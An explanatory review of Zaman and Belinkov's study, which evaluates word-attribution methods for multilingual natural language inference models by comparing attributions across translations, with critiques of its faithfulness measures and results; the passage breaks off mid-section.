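# Zaman and Belinkov's multilingual evaluation of attribution methods in natural language inference

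## Attribution methods and the two ways of judging them

An attribution method scores each word of an input for its importance to a language model's output. Researchers have proposed many such methods, and two of them will often pick out different words in the same sentence, so users need a way to tell which to believe. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) proposed a new test for this in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They first posted the paper in April 2022, while Kerem Zaman was an undergraduate in computer engineering at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Yonatan Belinkov, of the Technion in Haifa, had supervised the project remotely since April 2021, according to Zaman's CV. The final version appeared in December 2022 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing.

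Zaman and Belinkov introduce a test that compares the scores an attribution method gives a multilingual model's input words in an English sentence with the scores it gives the matching words in the sentence's translations. They use this test and several older ones to rank eight attribution methods, each computed in more than one way. They also release e-XNLI, a multilingual dataset in which each example comes with the words that supposedly justify its label.

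### The task and what a method returns

All the experiments use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The label is contradiction because someone holding a stick is not empty-handed.

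An NLI model turns such a pair into three numbers, one for each label, and chooses the label with the largest number. An attribution method takes the trained model and this one pair and returns a number for every word, such as 0.8 for "stick", 0.7 for "empty-handed" and 0.02 for "An" (invented figures). Human annotators have done something similar by hand, marking "holds a stick" and "empty-handed" for this pair. A set of words marked this way is called a highlight.

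### Faithfulness and plausibility

The invented scores above look sensible, but we can learn little about the model from that. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process the model used to reach its output.

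In NLI, a plausible explanation of a model's prediction may not be faithful to the model. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding by Gururangan and others that a model given only the hypothesis still gets 67% of the labels right in SNLI, the standard English dataset, whereas guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. The model can do this because the people who wrote the data used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly in contradictions. Suppose that a model labels "A man is running a race" and "A man is sleeping" as a contradiction purely because of the word "sleeping". A person would mark both "running" and "sleeping" to explain the label, but that explanation is wrong about this model. An explanation that marks only "sleeping" is faithful, though a reader may find it incomplete.

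Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why the distinction matters with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they ask for measures of the degree of faithfulness instead of a binary verdict.

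Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing attribution scores with human highlights. They have to test faithfulness indirectly because there are no known correct scores to compare against.

### The eight methods

Zaman and Belinkov divide attribution methods into those that use gradients, those that perturb the input and those that fit a simpler model, a grouping they take from *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020). For many of the implementations they use the open-source library described in *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020). In the formulas below, f is the output to be explained and uₖ is one component of a word's embedding, the vector of d numbers that represents the word at the model's input.

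Four of the methods start from the gradient ∂f/∂uₖ, the rate at which the output changes as that component changes. Saliency takes its absolute value, |∂f/∂uₖ|. The method comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to show which areas of a picture bear on a given class. InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the component itself, uₖ × ∂f/∂uₖ. Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the word, while the product estimates how much the word contributed to the output. They call this contribution saliency, so in their terms the Saliency method measures sensitivity.

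Guided Backpropagation also computes a gradient, but it lets only positive values pass back through the network's ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. BERT and its multilingual relatives use a smoother function, GELU, instead of ReLU, so on these models the rule should have no effect and the method should produce the ordinary gradient with its sign kept.

Integrated Gradients addresses a weakness of the other three methods. When a model makes a very confident prediction, its output can flatten out, and the gradient falls close to zero even for words that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by using gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. The score is (uₖ − bₖ) multiplied by the average of ∂f/∂uₖ at m points on the line, where bₖ is the baseline component. The scores of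 all components add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness, which holds approximately when m is finite. Zaman and Belinkov's baseline for each word is the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings short inputs up to a common length. They choose m from 50, 75 and 100 using validation data.

Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling perturb the input. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with the padding vector and records the change in output, f(x) − f(x without the word). Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had done the same with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering one portion at a time. Occlusion can miss important words when either of two is enough for the answer, because removing just one changes the output very little. Shapley Value Sampling handles such cases better. It starts with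 an input made of padding, restores the real words one by one in random order, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages over several orders (25 samples in this paper). Its experiments took a few days, compared with an hour or less for the gradient methods.

LIME is the only method that works by simplification. It makes copies of the input with random subsets of words replaced by padding, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, whose coefficients become the word scores. Zaman and Belinkov kept the library's default of 50 copies. Pairs in e-SNLI average about 27 tokens by Atanasova and colleagues' count, so the linear model has to estimate about 27 coefficients from 50 data points. A poor result for LIME may therefore be due more to the small number of copies than to the method itself.

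Activation fits none of the groups. In general, it returns the values inside a chosen layer. Zaman and Belinkov choose the embedding layer, so the score for each component is uₖ. The calculation does not use the output f. Two models with identical embeddings would receive identical Activation scores even if they gave opposite answers to every question, which makes it hard to see how the method could explain an answer.

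### Which output, and how to get one score per word

Each method explains a particular quantity, and Zaman and Belinkov test two. The first, used in most earlier studies, is the score of the model's top prediction. The second is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It is computed here against the correct label, so it rises as the model gives that label a lower probability.

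The choice between the top score and the loss as the output to explain matters more for some methods than for others. A word that pushes the model towards a correct answer raises the top score and lowers the loss, so a method with signed scores will rate the word positively for the top score and negatively for the loss. This can reverse the ranking of words. Saliency ignores signs, so it is largely unaffected. If the top score is a probability p and the model is right, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p. Every word's saliency score therefore changes by the same factor, and the ranking stays the same. When the model is wrong, the top score concerns the label the model chose, while the loss concerns the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness for a related reason, which is that these labels bring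 in human ideas of what the model should do.

The gradient methods and Activation return a score for each of the d components of a word's vector, where d is in the hundreds, so a second choice is how to combine these scores into one number. Zaman and Belinkov do this in two ways. Mean aggregation averages the scores, (1/d) Σ sₖ, while L2 aggregation takes the square root of the sum of their squares, √(Σ sₖ²).

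For example, a word with only three components, scored 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, has a mean of 0 because the positive and negative scores cancel. Its L2 score is √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.79. A second word with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.1 and an L2 score of about 0.17. The second word therefore ranks higher by the mean but lower by L2.

The drawback of L2 is that it discards direction. Component scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.79, and so do −0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, even though the first word counted for the output and the second against it. The mean distinguishes them, giving 0.4 and −0.4. It is also a reasonable choice for some methods. Bastings and Filippova define gradient times input as a dot product, which is the sum of the component scores. The mean is that sum divided by d, so both rank the words of a sentence identically. For Integrated Gradients, the sum has the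 completeness property, which L2 loses. Saliency differs because its component scores are already absolute values, so they cannot cancel.

Occlusion, Shapley Value Sampling and LIME replace whole word vectors and return one score per word, so they need no aggregation. The authors use two aggregations for each of the other five methods, which makes 13 variants, and run each variant with both outputs.

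### Tests that delete words

The usual way to test faithfulness is to remove the words with the highest scores and watch the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, turned this idea into two measures. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on input x, and r for the top-scored words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

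sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 for the pair about the stick. If removing "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" lowers this to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55, and higher is better. If those three words alone yield 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05, and lower is better. To avoid fixing the number of words in advance, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Zaman and Belinkov use the same percentages, which suit long documents better than NLI because 1% of a 27-token pair is about a quarter of a token.

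Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence with its key words missing is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, and that a model may behave erratically on it. The probability may drop because an important word is gone or because the input no longer resembles language, and the measure cannot separate the two causes. Sufficiency is more vulnerable to this problem because it gives the model only a handful of disconnected words. The opposite error is also possible. Atanasova and colleagues cite work in which models stayed confident when most of the input had been removed and the few remaining words made no sense to people. One remedy is to retrain the model on damaged inputs, as Hooker and others did for images, but DeYoung and colleagues chose to reuse the existing model.

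The objection also makes good scores harder to interpret. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for simple gradients and 0.081 for random scores. LIME may have found the words that matter, but it may also have an advantage that has little to do with intact sentences, because it builds its scores from the model's behaviour on inputs with words missing, which comprehensiveness also measures.

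### The gap, and the materials for filling it

Zaman and Belinkov saw two main shortcomings in this work. Its standard tests of faithfulness relied on damaged inputs, and its tests of plausibility were confined to English. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey from the year before, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and knew of only one that was not in English, a collection for machine translation. Unlike a damaged input, a translation is an altered input that is still a normal sentence, and NLI already had a dataset of translations. Zaman and Belinkov used the following datasets and models.

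| Name | What it is | Use in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | About 570,000 English NLI pairs | Training data for the English model |
| e-SNLI | SNLI with human highlights and written explanations | Answer key for plausibility |
| MNLI | English NLI pairs from many genres of text | Training data for the multilingual models |
| XNLI | NLI pairs translated into 15 languages, English included | Tests of faithfulness |
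| BERT | English language model from Google, 2018 | Tests of plausibility |
| mBERT | Version of BERT for about 100 languages | Tests of faithfulness |
| XLM-R (base size) | Multilingual model from Facebook, 2019 | Tests of faithfulness |

The two multilingual models were trained on the NLI task only in English and then tested on the other languages as well. On XNLI, mBERT's accuracy ranges from 81% in English to 51% in Swahili, and XLM-R's from 84% in English to 65% in Urdu.

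## Testing faithfulness by comparing translations

A translation replaces almost every word of a sentence but keeps its meaning. Suppose a multilingual model labels an English NLI pair a contradiction and gives the German version the same label for the same reason. A faithful attribution method should then give its highest scores to corresponding words in the two languages. Zaman and Belinkov measure how well attribution methods do this and call the result cross-lingual faithfulness.

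### From two sets of scores to one number

The procedure takes an XNLI pair in English and in one other language. The same model labels both versions, and the same attribution method scores the words of each. Because the versions differ in length and word order, the next step is to work out which words correspond. Zaman and Belinkov use awesome-align, a tool by Dou and Neubig that matches words whose vectors are similar. Each English word then receives the summed scores of the foreign words matched to it:

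ω̄ₖ = Σ ωⱼ, summed over every j for which (k, j) is in A

Here ωⱼ is the score of the j-th foreign word, ω̄ₖ is the score carried over to the k-th English word, and A is the set of matched pairs. Take "The train leaves at 8pm" and "Der Zug fährt um 20 Uhr", with invented scores for both:

| English word | Its score | German match | Score carried over | Rank in English | Rank carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
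| The | .05 | Der (.04) | .04 | 5 | 5 |
| train | .30 | Zug (.35) | .35 | 2 | 2 |
| leaves | .20 | fährt (.10) | .10 | 3 | 4 |
| at | .10 | um (.12) | .12 | 4 | 3 |
| 8pm | .50 | 20 (.25), Uhr (.20) | .45 | 1 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores the size of the scores. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For n words, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Only "leaves" and "at" change places here, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Mistakes in matching words can lower the correlation. If the aligner had linked "8pm" to "20" but missed "Uhr", "train" would have ranked above "8pm" and the correlation would have been 0.8.

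The last step averages these correlations over all examples and languages:

ρ = 1/(C − 1) × 1/M × Σ_c Σ_i ρ(c, i)

C is the number of languages including English, M is the number of examples, and ρ(c, i) is the correlation between English and language c on example i. The main experiments use English plus Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, in which both models do comparatively well, so C is 5. Every comparison is between English and one other language, because the models perform best in English and the aligner was trained on pairs that included it.

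Under this formula, an English word with no match gets a score of 0. The word then ranks last if the method gives only positive scores, as Saliency does, but somewhere in the middle if the method gives signed scores, because words that count against the output have negative scores and rank below it. A missing match can therefore affect one method's results more than another's.

### Similar inputs and similar outputs

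The test is based on Jacovi and Goldberg's Corollary 2, which states that an interpretation system is unfaithful "if it provides different interpretations for similar inputs and ...". They derive it from the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They found this assumption implicit in other researchers' tests and left the discussion of its merits for later. They note that such tests are difficult to apply to language because text is discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Translation avoids this difficulty if the model treats a translation as a similar input.

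Zaman and Belinkov check this by comparing the models' internal vectors. They take 5,000 XNLI test examples, record the vector the model computes for each one just before predicting a label, and group the vectors in batches of eight. They then compare each batch in one language with its translations and ten random batches in the other language to find the most similar. Guessing would pick the translations about one time in eleven. The translations are the closest match more often in multilingual models than in monolingual ones, both before and after training on NLI.

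One of the control models makes this result harder to interpret. A BERT trained only on Turkish picks the right batch more often than the English BERT fine-tuned on NLI, and Zaman and Belinkov leave the reason to further investigation. Names, numbers and punctuation often survive translation, so perhaps a model can match some batches without understanding either language. The measure of resemblance, centred kernel alignment, is also lenient. It compares the pattern of similarities among eight examples with the pattern among their translations, so two languages could occupy quite different regions of the model's vector space and still match well. The check gives good evidence that translations resemble each other more than random examples do, but it doesn't establish how similar two inputs have to be before Corollary 2 applies.

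The corollary also requires similar outputs, but the formula omits this condition. It averages over all M examples, and the paper describes no step that removes those where the model labels the two versions differently. mBERT labels 81.5% of the English pairs correctly but only 69.5% of the Bulgarian ones, so at least 12% of pairs must get a correct label in English and a wrong one in Bulgarian. The same subtraction gives at least 5% for XLM-R in Spanish, the smallest gap among the four languages. The actual rates of differing labels are probably well above these minimums, since a model can also be wrong only in English, or wrong in a different way in each language.

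A faithful method should not be consistent on these pairs, because the model's decision changes between the two translations. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that interpretations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar, so a method that correctly reflects the change gets a lower score.

The results for Occlusion may show the effect. Its cross-lingual faithfulness is .148 when it explains the top prediction and .205 when it explains the loss. If the top score is a probability, switching to the loss should make almost no difference on pairs that the model labels correctly in both languages, because it reverses the importance ranking of the words in both. Most of the gap must then come from pairs that the model mislabels in at least one language. When the two predicted labels differ, explaining the top prediction compares the reasons for different labels, whereas explaining the loss uses the correct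 label in both languages.

The quality of the word alignments also matters. Zaman and Belinkov replaced the aligner's similarity values with random numbers and reran several attribution methods on one mBERT model. The correlations fell to nearly zero. The correlations therefore depend on matching the right words, not on something common to any two lists of scores. The test does not show how many errors the real aligner makes, or whether it makes more in some languages than in others.

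The advantage over tests that delete words depends on translations belonging to the model's training distribution. They do belong to the pretraining distribution, since mBERT and XLM-R were pretrained on ordinary text in all these languages. But both models were trained for NLI only on English pairs, and their lower accuracy in other languages suggests that the task is less familiar in those languages. A Bulgarian pair is still a much more natural input than an English pair with its key words missing. Zaman and Belinkov's method therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but "eliminates", the word they use in their abstract, is too strong.

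### A consistent score that ignores the decision

Researchers can use Corollary 2 to infer that an inconsistent method is unfaithful, but not that a consistent method is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the underlying assumption as more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. A method that scored each word by its number of letters might be fairly consistent between English and German, but it would reveal nothing about the model.

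The paper's tables contain a real case of this kind, which Zaman and Belinkov do not discuss. Activation never uses the model's output. With L2 aggregation, it is just the length of a word's input vector, or embedding norm. Yet it scores close to InputXGradient with L2 aggregation, the method with the highest overall score, and sometimes scores higher. The figures below are for explanations of the top prediction.

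| Languages and model | Embedding norm | InputXGradient (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Four main languages, both models | .697 | .720 |
| Four main languages, mBERT | .699 | .707 |
| Four main languages, XLM-R | .694 | .734 |
| Swahili, mBERT | .499 | .460 |
| Swahili, XLM-R | .545 | .525 |
| Urdu, mBERT | .569 | .552 |
| Urdu, XLM-R | .482 | .503 |
| Thai, mBERT | .213 | .292 |
| Thai, XLM-R | .201 | .275 |

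Activation with mean aggregation, which is equally independent of the model's decision, also scores higher than InputXGradient with mBERT, by .752 to .718 in Spanish and by a narrow margin in French.

Training on NLI probably changes the embedding norms very little. Zaman and Belinkov trained each model three times from different random seeds, and the spread of the embedding norm's scores across the three runs rounds to zero, as one would expect if the vectors had hardly moved from their pretrained values. The norms agree across languages partly because a number or a name often has the same vector in both versions of a sentence. The norm may also vary with how common a word is, which translation tends to preserve.

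Much of the consistency behind InputXGradient's winning score may come from the word's vector. With L2 aggregation, the gradient alone (Saliency) scores .566, the vector alone scores .697, and their product (InputXGradient) scores .720. The vector's norm ignores the model's decision, so InputXGradient scores only about .02 more than a method that ignores the decision can. That baseline of about .70 is far above the score of about 0 that random alignments suggest for an uninformative method.

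The embedding norm would fail other tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained model's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. Randomising every layer above the embeddings would make the model's answers worthless but leave the norms unchanged. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the design of these checks, because features of the task can confound them, but keeps the principle that a method independent of a model should not be used to explain it.

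It would also help to test whether explanations change when they should. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) hypothesizes that a faithful method's explanations change on inputs that fool the model, and measures how much they change. Researchers could run a similar test on XNLI without attacking the model. They could separate the pairs that the model labels the same way in both languages from those it labels differently, and calculate the correlation for each group. A faithful method should be less consistent when the labels differ. The embedding norm could serve as a control, since any difference it showed between the groups would have to come from the words or their alignment.

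The best defence of cross-lingual faithfulness is that it can still help to rule methods out. Guided Backpropagation with mean aggregation scores .003, so its ranking of the words in a sentence is unrelated to its ranking of their translations, and a user has good reason to distrust it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives some theoretical support for this use. It proves that, for small changes to an input, an explanation that is much more sensitive than the model must have at least a certain level of error in describing the model. Cross-lingual faithfulness also gives a degree of consistency instead of a pass or a fail, as Jacovi and Goldberg had asked.

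Later papers disagree about how much more to claim. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists similar explanations for similar inputs as one criterion among several, and treats its own test, which concerns a model's parameters, as only a necessary condition. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. If robustness means stability under translation, the embedding norm is a counterexample to any such general rule. Other forms of robustness may do better, but each would need a similar check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

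### Is the method inconsistent, or the model?

Even a low score is grounds for rejecting a method only if the model reasons the same way in both languages. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already raised this objection to consistency tests in general in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They argue that when attribution scores change between similar inputs, the model's reasoning may have changed too. Getting the same label for both inputs is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because very different calculations can produce the same label when there are only two or three to choose from.

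Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem without relying on any attribution method by building a two-stage model. An extractor selects some of the words, 40% of them for NLI, and a classifier chooses the label from those words alone, so the selected words are the information the model used. Ju and colleagues then replaced up to a tenth of the words in each input, looking for changes that kept the meaning and the label but altered the selection as much as possible. On English NLI pairs, the overlap between the old and new selections (where 1 means identical) fell to .43 or .52, depending on the test set. On film reviews it fell to .32, and in about a third of cases the two selections had no words in common.

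These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, whereas nobody chose the XNLI translations to confuse a model. The experiment shows that a model can change its reasoning while keeping its answer, but it doesn't measure how often mBERT or XLM-R does so between English and German. However, a translation changes far more than a tenth of the words.

*Do Multi-Lingual Pre-trained Language Models Reveal Consistent Token Attributions in Different Languages?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made almost the same comparison four months before Zaman and Belinkov posted their paper. Wang and colleagues used a single attribution method, Integrated Gradients, and added together the scores for each word's dimensions. Their measure, Cross-lingual Consistency of Token Attributions, normalises the scores in each sentence and matches them with those in its translation, pairing as much of the score as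 possible with words of similar meaning. On XNLI, English compared with itself scores 1, and no other language scores above about .35. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that multilingual models give different importance to words with the same meaning in different languages.

The low numbers are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The measure multiplies each matched quantity by the similarity of the two words' vectors in a shared space, so even perfectly consistent attributions score below 1 unless translations have identical vectors. Wang and colleagues' five models also score almost the same, between .330 and .352 in Spanish and between .194 and .206 in Arabic, which suggests that the shared vectors determine much of the result. Aggregation also affects the score. In Zaman and Belinkov's experiments, Integrated Gradients scores .188 with mean aggregation, which ranks words exactly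 as a sum does, and .610 with L2. A researcher who tried only the sum could easily blame the models for an inconsistency that largely disappears with L2.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the model matters. Wang and colleagues found that attributions were more consistent in languages where the models performed better. Zaman and Belinkov found the same across seven languages, with a correlation of .83 between accuracy and cross-lingual faithfulness. But changes in the model's reasoning cannot explain every drop in score. The embedding norm does not depend on that reasoning, yet its score falls from about .70 in the four main languages to about .20 in Thai. Possible causes are poor alignment and the way the models divide Thai text into tokens. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of attributions for models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, describes how splitting words into many tokens dilutes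 each token's score, but finds that this alone does not explain the differences between languages.

Zaman and Belinkov don't cite either of the two earlier papers, but their design partly answers them. Every method explains the same models on the same sentences, so a change in a model's reasoning between languages cannot by itself explain why two methods get different scores. Such a change can still distort the methods' ranking, because if a model relies on different words in German than in English, a method that detects this will score below one that misses it.

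Ju and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the problem: training the model to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, and leaving out predictions made with low confidence. The second would be easy to apply to XNLI and would probably also remove many of the pairs that receive different labels in the two languages.

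## Which methods scored best on faithfulness and on plausibility

InputXGradient with L2 aggregation scored highest on cross-lingual faithfulness. Saliency and Guided Backpropagation matched human highlights most closely, but their lead was too small to mean much.

Zaman and Belinkov averaged every faithfulness score over six models, three mBERT and three XLM-R. The cross-lingual scores cover the four main languages, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the English part of XNLI. The plausibility scores come from separate English BERT models. The table gives the scores for explanations of the top prediction. Higher scores are better except for sufficiency.

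| Method | Cross-lingual faithfulness | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient (L2) | .720 | .315 | .248 | .651 |
| Activation (L2), the embedding norm | .697 | .311 | .321 | .437 |
| Integrated Gradients (L2) | .610 | .310 | .267 | .633 |
| Saliency (mean) | .568 | .308 | .259 | .653 |
| Saliency (L2) | .566 | .316 | .264 | .653 |
| Guided Backpropagation (L2) | .566 | .316 | .264 | .653 |
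| Activation (mean) | .555 | .278 | .255 | .230 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | .228 | .291 | .279 | .522 |
| Integrated Gradients (mean) | .188 | .304 | .286 | .473 |
| Occlusion | .148 | .290 | .289 | .547 |
| InputXGradient (mean) | .059 | .295 | .281 | .395 |
| LIME | .042 | .297 | .289 | .407 |
| Guided Backpropagation (mean) | .003 | .285 | .274 | .413 |

InputXGradient with L2 scores highest on both mBERT (.707) and XLM-R (.734). The order below it depends on the model. Saliency with L2 scores higher than Integrated Gradients with L2 on mBERT (.628 to .591) but lower on XLM-R (.505 to .628).

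### Aggregation matters far more than the output

Three of the methods rank near the top with L2 but near the bottom with the mean. InputXGradient falls from .720 to .059, Integrated Gradients from .610 to .188, and Guided Backpropagation from .566 to .003, while Saliency does not fall.

The methods other than Saliency likely score poorly with the mean because their positive and negative values cancel out. Saliency's values are all positive, and it scores .568 with the mean. Atanasova and colleagues, who also got poor results with the mean, conjecture that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. Saliency's score is evidence against this, because Saliency averages as many values per word as the other methods.

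An experiment in which the important tokens were known in advance also favours L2. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens into English texts and let those tokens determine the label. A BERT trained partly on such texts labelled nearly all of them correctly, while a BERT that had never seen the tokens did no better than guessing, so the trained model must have been using them. Ranking tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient put the artificial ones in the top places 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the kind of shortcut. Ranking by the mean of the gradient did so 34% to 46% of the time. One would expect roughly that result if the important token had a large score with an arbitrary sign, because it would then rank at the top about half the time and at the bottom otherwise.

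The result does not hold for every network. On an LSTM, an older type of language model, the L2 norm found only about half of the artificial tokens in most of the tests. Bastings and colleagues also did not try InputXGradient with L2, so Zaman and Belinkov's top-scoring method still has not been tested in this way.

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient methods are usually more faithful than perturbation methods. However, Shapley Value Sampling scores higher than three of the four gradient methods when those use the mean. The scores divide more neatly by whether a variant keeps the sign. Every variant that discards it scores at least .566, and every variant that keeps it scores .228 or less, except Activation with the mean, which ignores the model's output. Keeping the sign makes the test harder because the two translations must agree on whether each word counts for or against the output,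 as well as on how much it matters. Taking the absolute values of the Occlusion and Shapley scores would show how much of their disadvantage comes from this, but Zaman and Belinkov do not report doing so.

Explaining the loss instead of the top prediction changes the scores much less. InputXGradient with L2 moves from .7202 to .7208, and no variant moves by more than .06. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients with the mean gain the most. The paper's advice to explain the loss is also of limited use, because a user with a new input does not have the correct label.

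### Why two methods have identical scores

Guided Backpropagation with L2 and Saliency with L2 have identical scores in every table of the paper, including the results for individual models and languages. Zaman and Belinkov do not comment on this. The two methods are probably the same calculation on these models.

Guided Backpropagation should return the ordinary gradient here, since it changes only ReLU units and these models use GELU. The source code of Captum, the library used for the experiments, confirms that the method alters only ReLU modules. Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation gives GELU as the default activation function, and *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) lists it for RoBERTa, whose architecture XLM-R shares. Saliency is the absolute value of the ordinary gradient, so the two methods should match under L2 aggregation, which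 removes the sign.

This is an inference from the code and the model descriptions, but other work supports it. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, made the same observation about their language component. Atanasova and colleagues also report the same score, .615, for both methods with BERT on e-SNLI.

The comparison therefore contains seven distinct methods. The paper recommends both Saliency and Guided Backpropagation with L2 for plausible explanations, but these are the same method. The score of .003 for Guided Backpropagation with the mean is the score of the plain averaged gradient, and does not show how Guided Backpropagation would perform on a network with ReLUs.

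### Results by language

Zaman and Belinkov repeated the cross-lingual test in Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the three languages where the models performed worst. The figures below are averages over all methods, aggregations and outputs.

| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | French | Thai | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual faithfulness | .36 | .38 | .41 | .40 | .14 | .27 | .25 |
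| NLI accuracy | .73 | .74 | .77 | .76 | .63 | .58 | .62 |

Faithfulness and accuracy correlate at .83 (p = .02), mostly because of the gap between the four stronger languages and the three weaker ones. The four stronger languages rank in the same order on both measures, with Spanish first and Bulgarian last. Among the three weaker languages, Thai has the highest accuracy but by far the lowest faithfulness.

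The Thai results are evidence against accuracy driving the scores. XLM-R labels 71% of Thai pairs correctly and mBERT only 55%, but both InputXGradient and Saliency with L2 score lower on XLM-R. Similarity to English may explain part of the correlation between accuracy and the scores, since it could make a language both easier for the model and easier to align.

The ranking is less stable in languages where the model performs worse. On mBERT in Thai, Shapley Value Sampling (.300) scores slightly higher than InputXGradient with L2 (.292), although its score varies by .063 between seeds. LIME also has odd scores on XLM-R. When used to explain the loss, it scores .185 in Swahili, .155 in Thai and .108 in Urdu, but averages .042 in the four languages where the model performs better. The paper gives no reason for this. One possible cause is a different setting in those runs.

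### Do tests that delete words tell the methods apart?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give all the methods similar scores. Zaman and Belinkov report a standard deviation across methods of 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency, compared with 0.25 for cross-lingual faithfulness. They infer that erasure-based tests like these cannot properly distinguish methods, because noise from out-of-distribution inputs hides the differences.

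The three standard deviations are not directly comparable because cross-lingual faithfulness is a correlation, while the erasure measures are changes in a probability, averaged over several amounts of deletion. The smallest deletions leave a short premise-hypothesis pair almost intact, so the methods' scores can differ only slightly at those levels.

A measure can also spread methods widely without ranking them by the right property. In the cross-lingual test, the embedding norm came second even though it ignores the model's decision. Sufficiency has a similar problem on mBERT. The best score for explaining the top prediction (.202) goes to Activation with the mean, which also ignores the decision, and the worst (.334) goes to the embedding norm. This gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, so an erasure-based test can clearly separate two methods and still rank a useless one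 first.

It is fairer to compare the spread across methods with the variation between seeds. For explanations of the top prediction, the reported seed variation averages about .008 for cross-lingual faithfulness, .018 for comprehensiveness and .017 for sufficiency. The differences between methods are therefore about thirty times the noise in the cross-lingual test, but about the same size as the noise in the erasure tests. Averaging over six models cuts the noise in comprehensiveness to about .007 if the seeds vary independently. That is enough to separate the best score (.316) from the worst (.278), but the top five variants lie within .006 of each other.

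The comprehensiveness ranking also varies by model. Integrated Gradients with the mean is second from last on mBERT and first on XLM-R. The ranking's agreement with the cross-lingual faithfulness ranking depends on which output is explained. Across the 13 variants, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is .69 for explanations of the top prediction, but only .06 for explanations of the loss.

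Zaman and Belinkov are right that their erasure scores cannot show which method is best. Their general claim about erasure is harder to defend, because in DeYoung and colleagues' results on e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was more than twice that of simple gradients. The variation across seeds also does not show that unfamiliar inputs cause the noise, since models trained from different seeds may rely on different words.

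Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give a more favourable verdict on erasure. They define the diagnosticity of a measure F as the probability that F prefers explanation u to explanation v, given that u is more faithful:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

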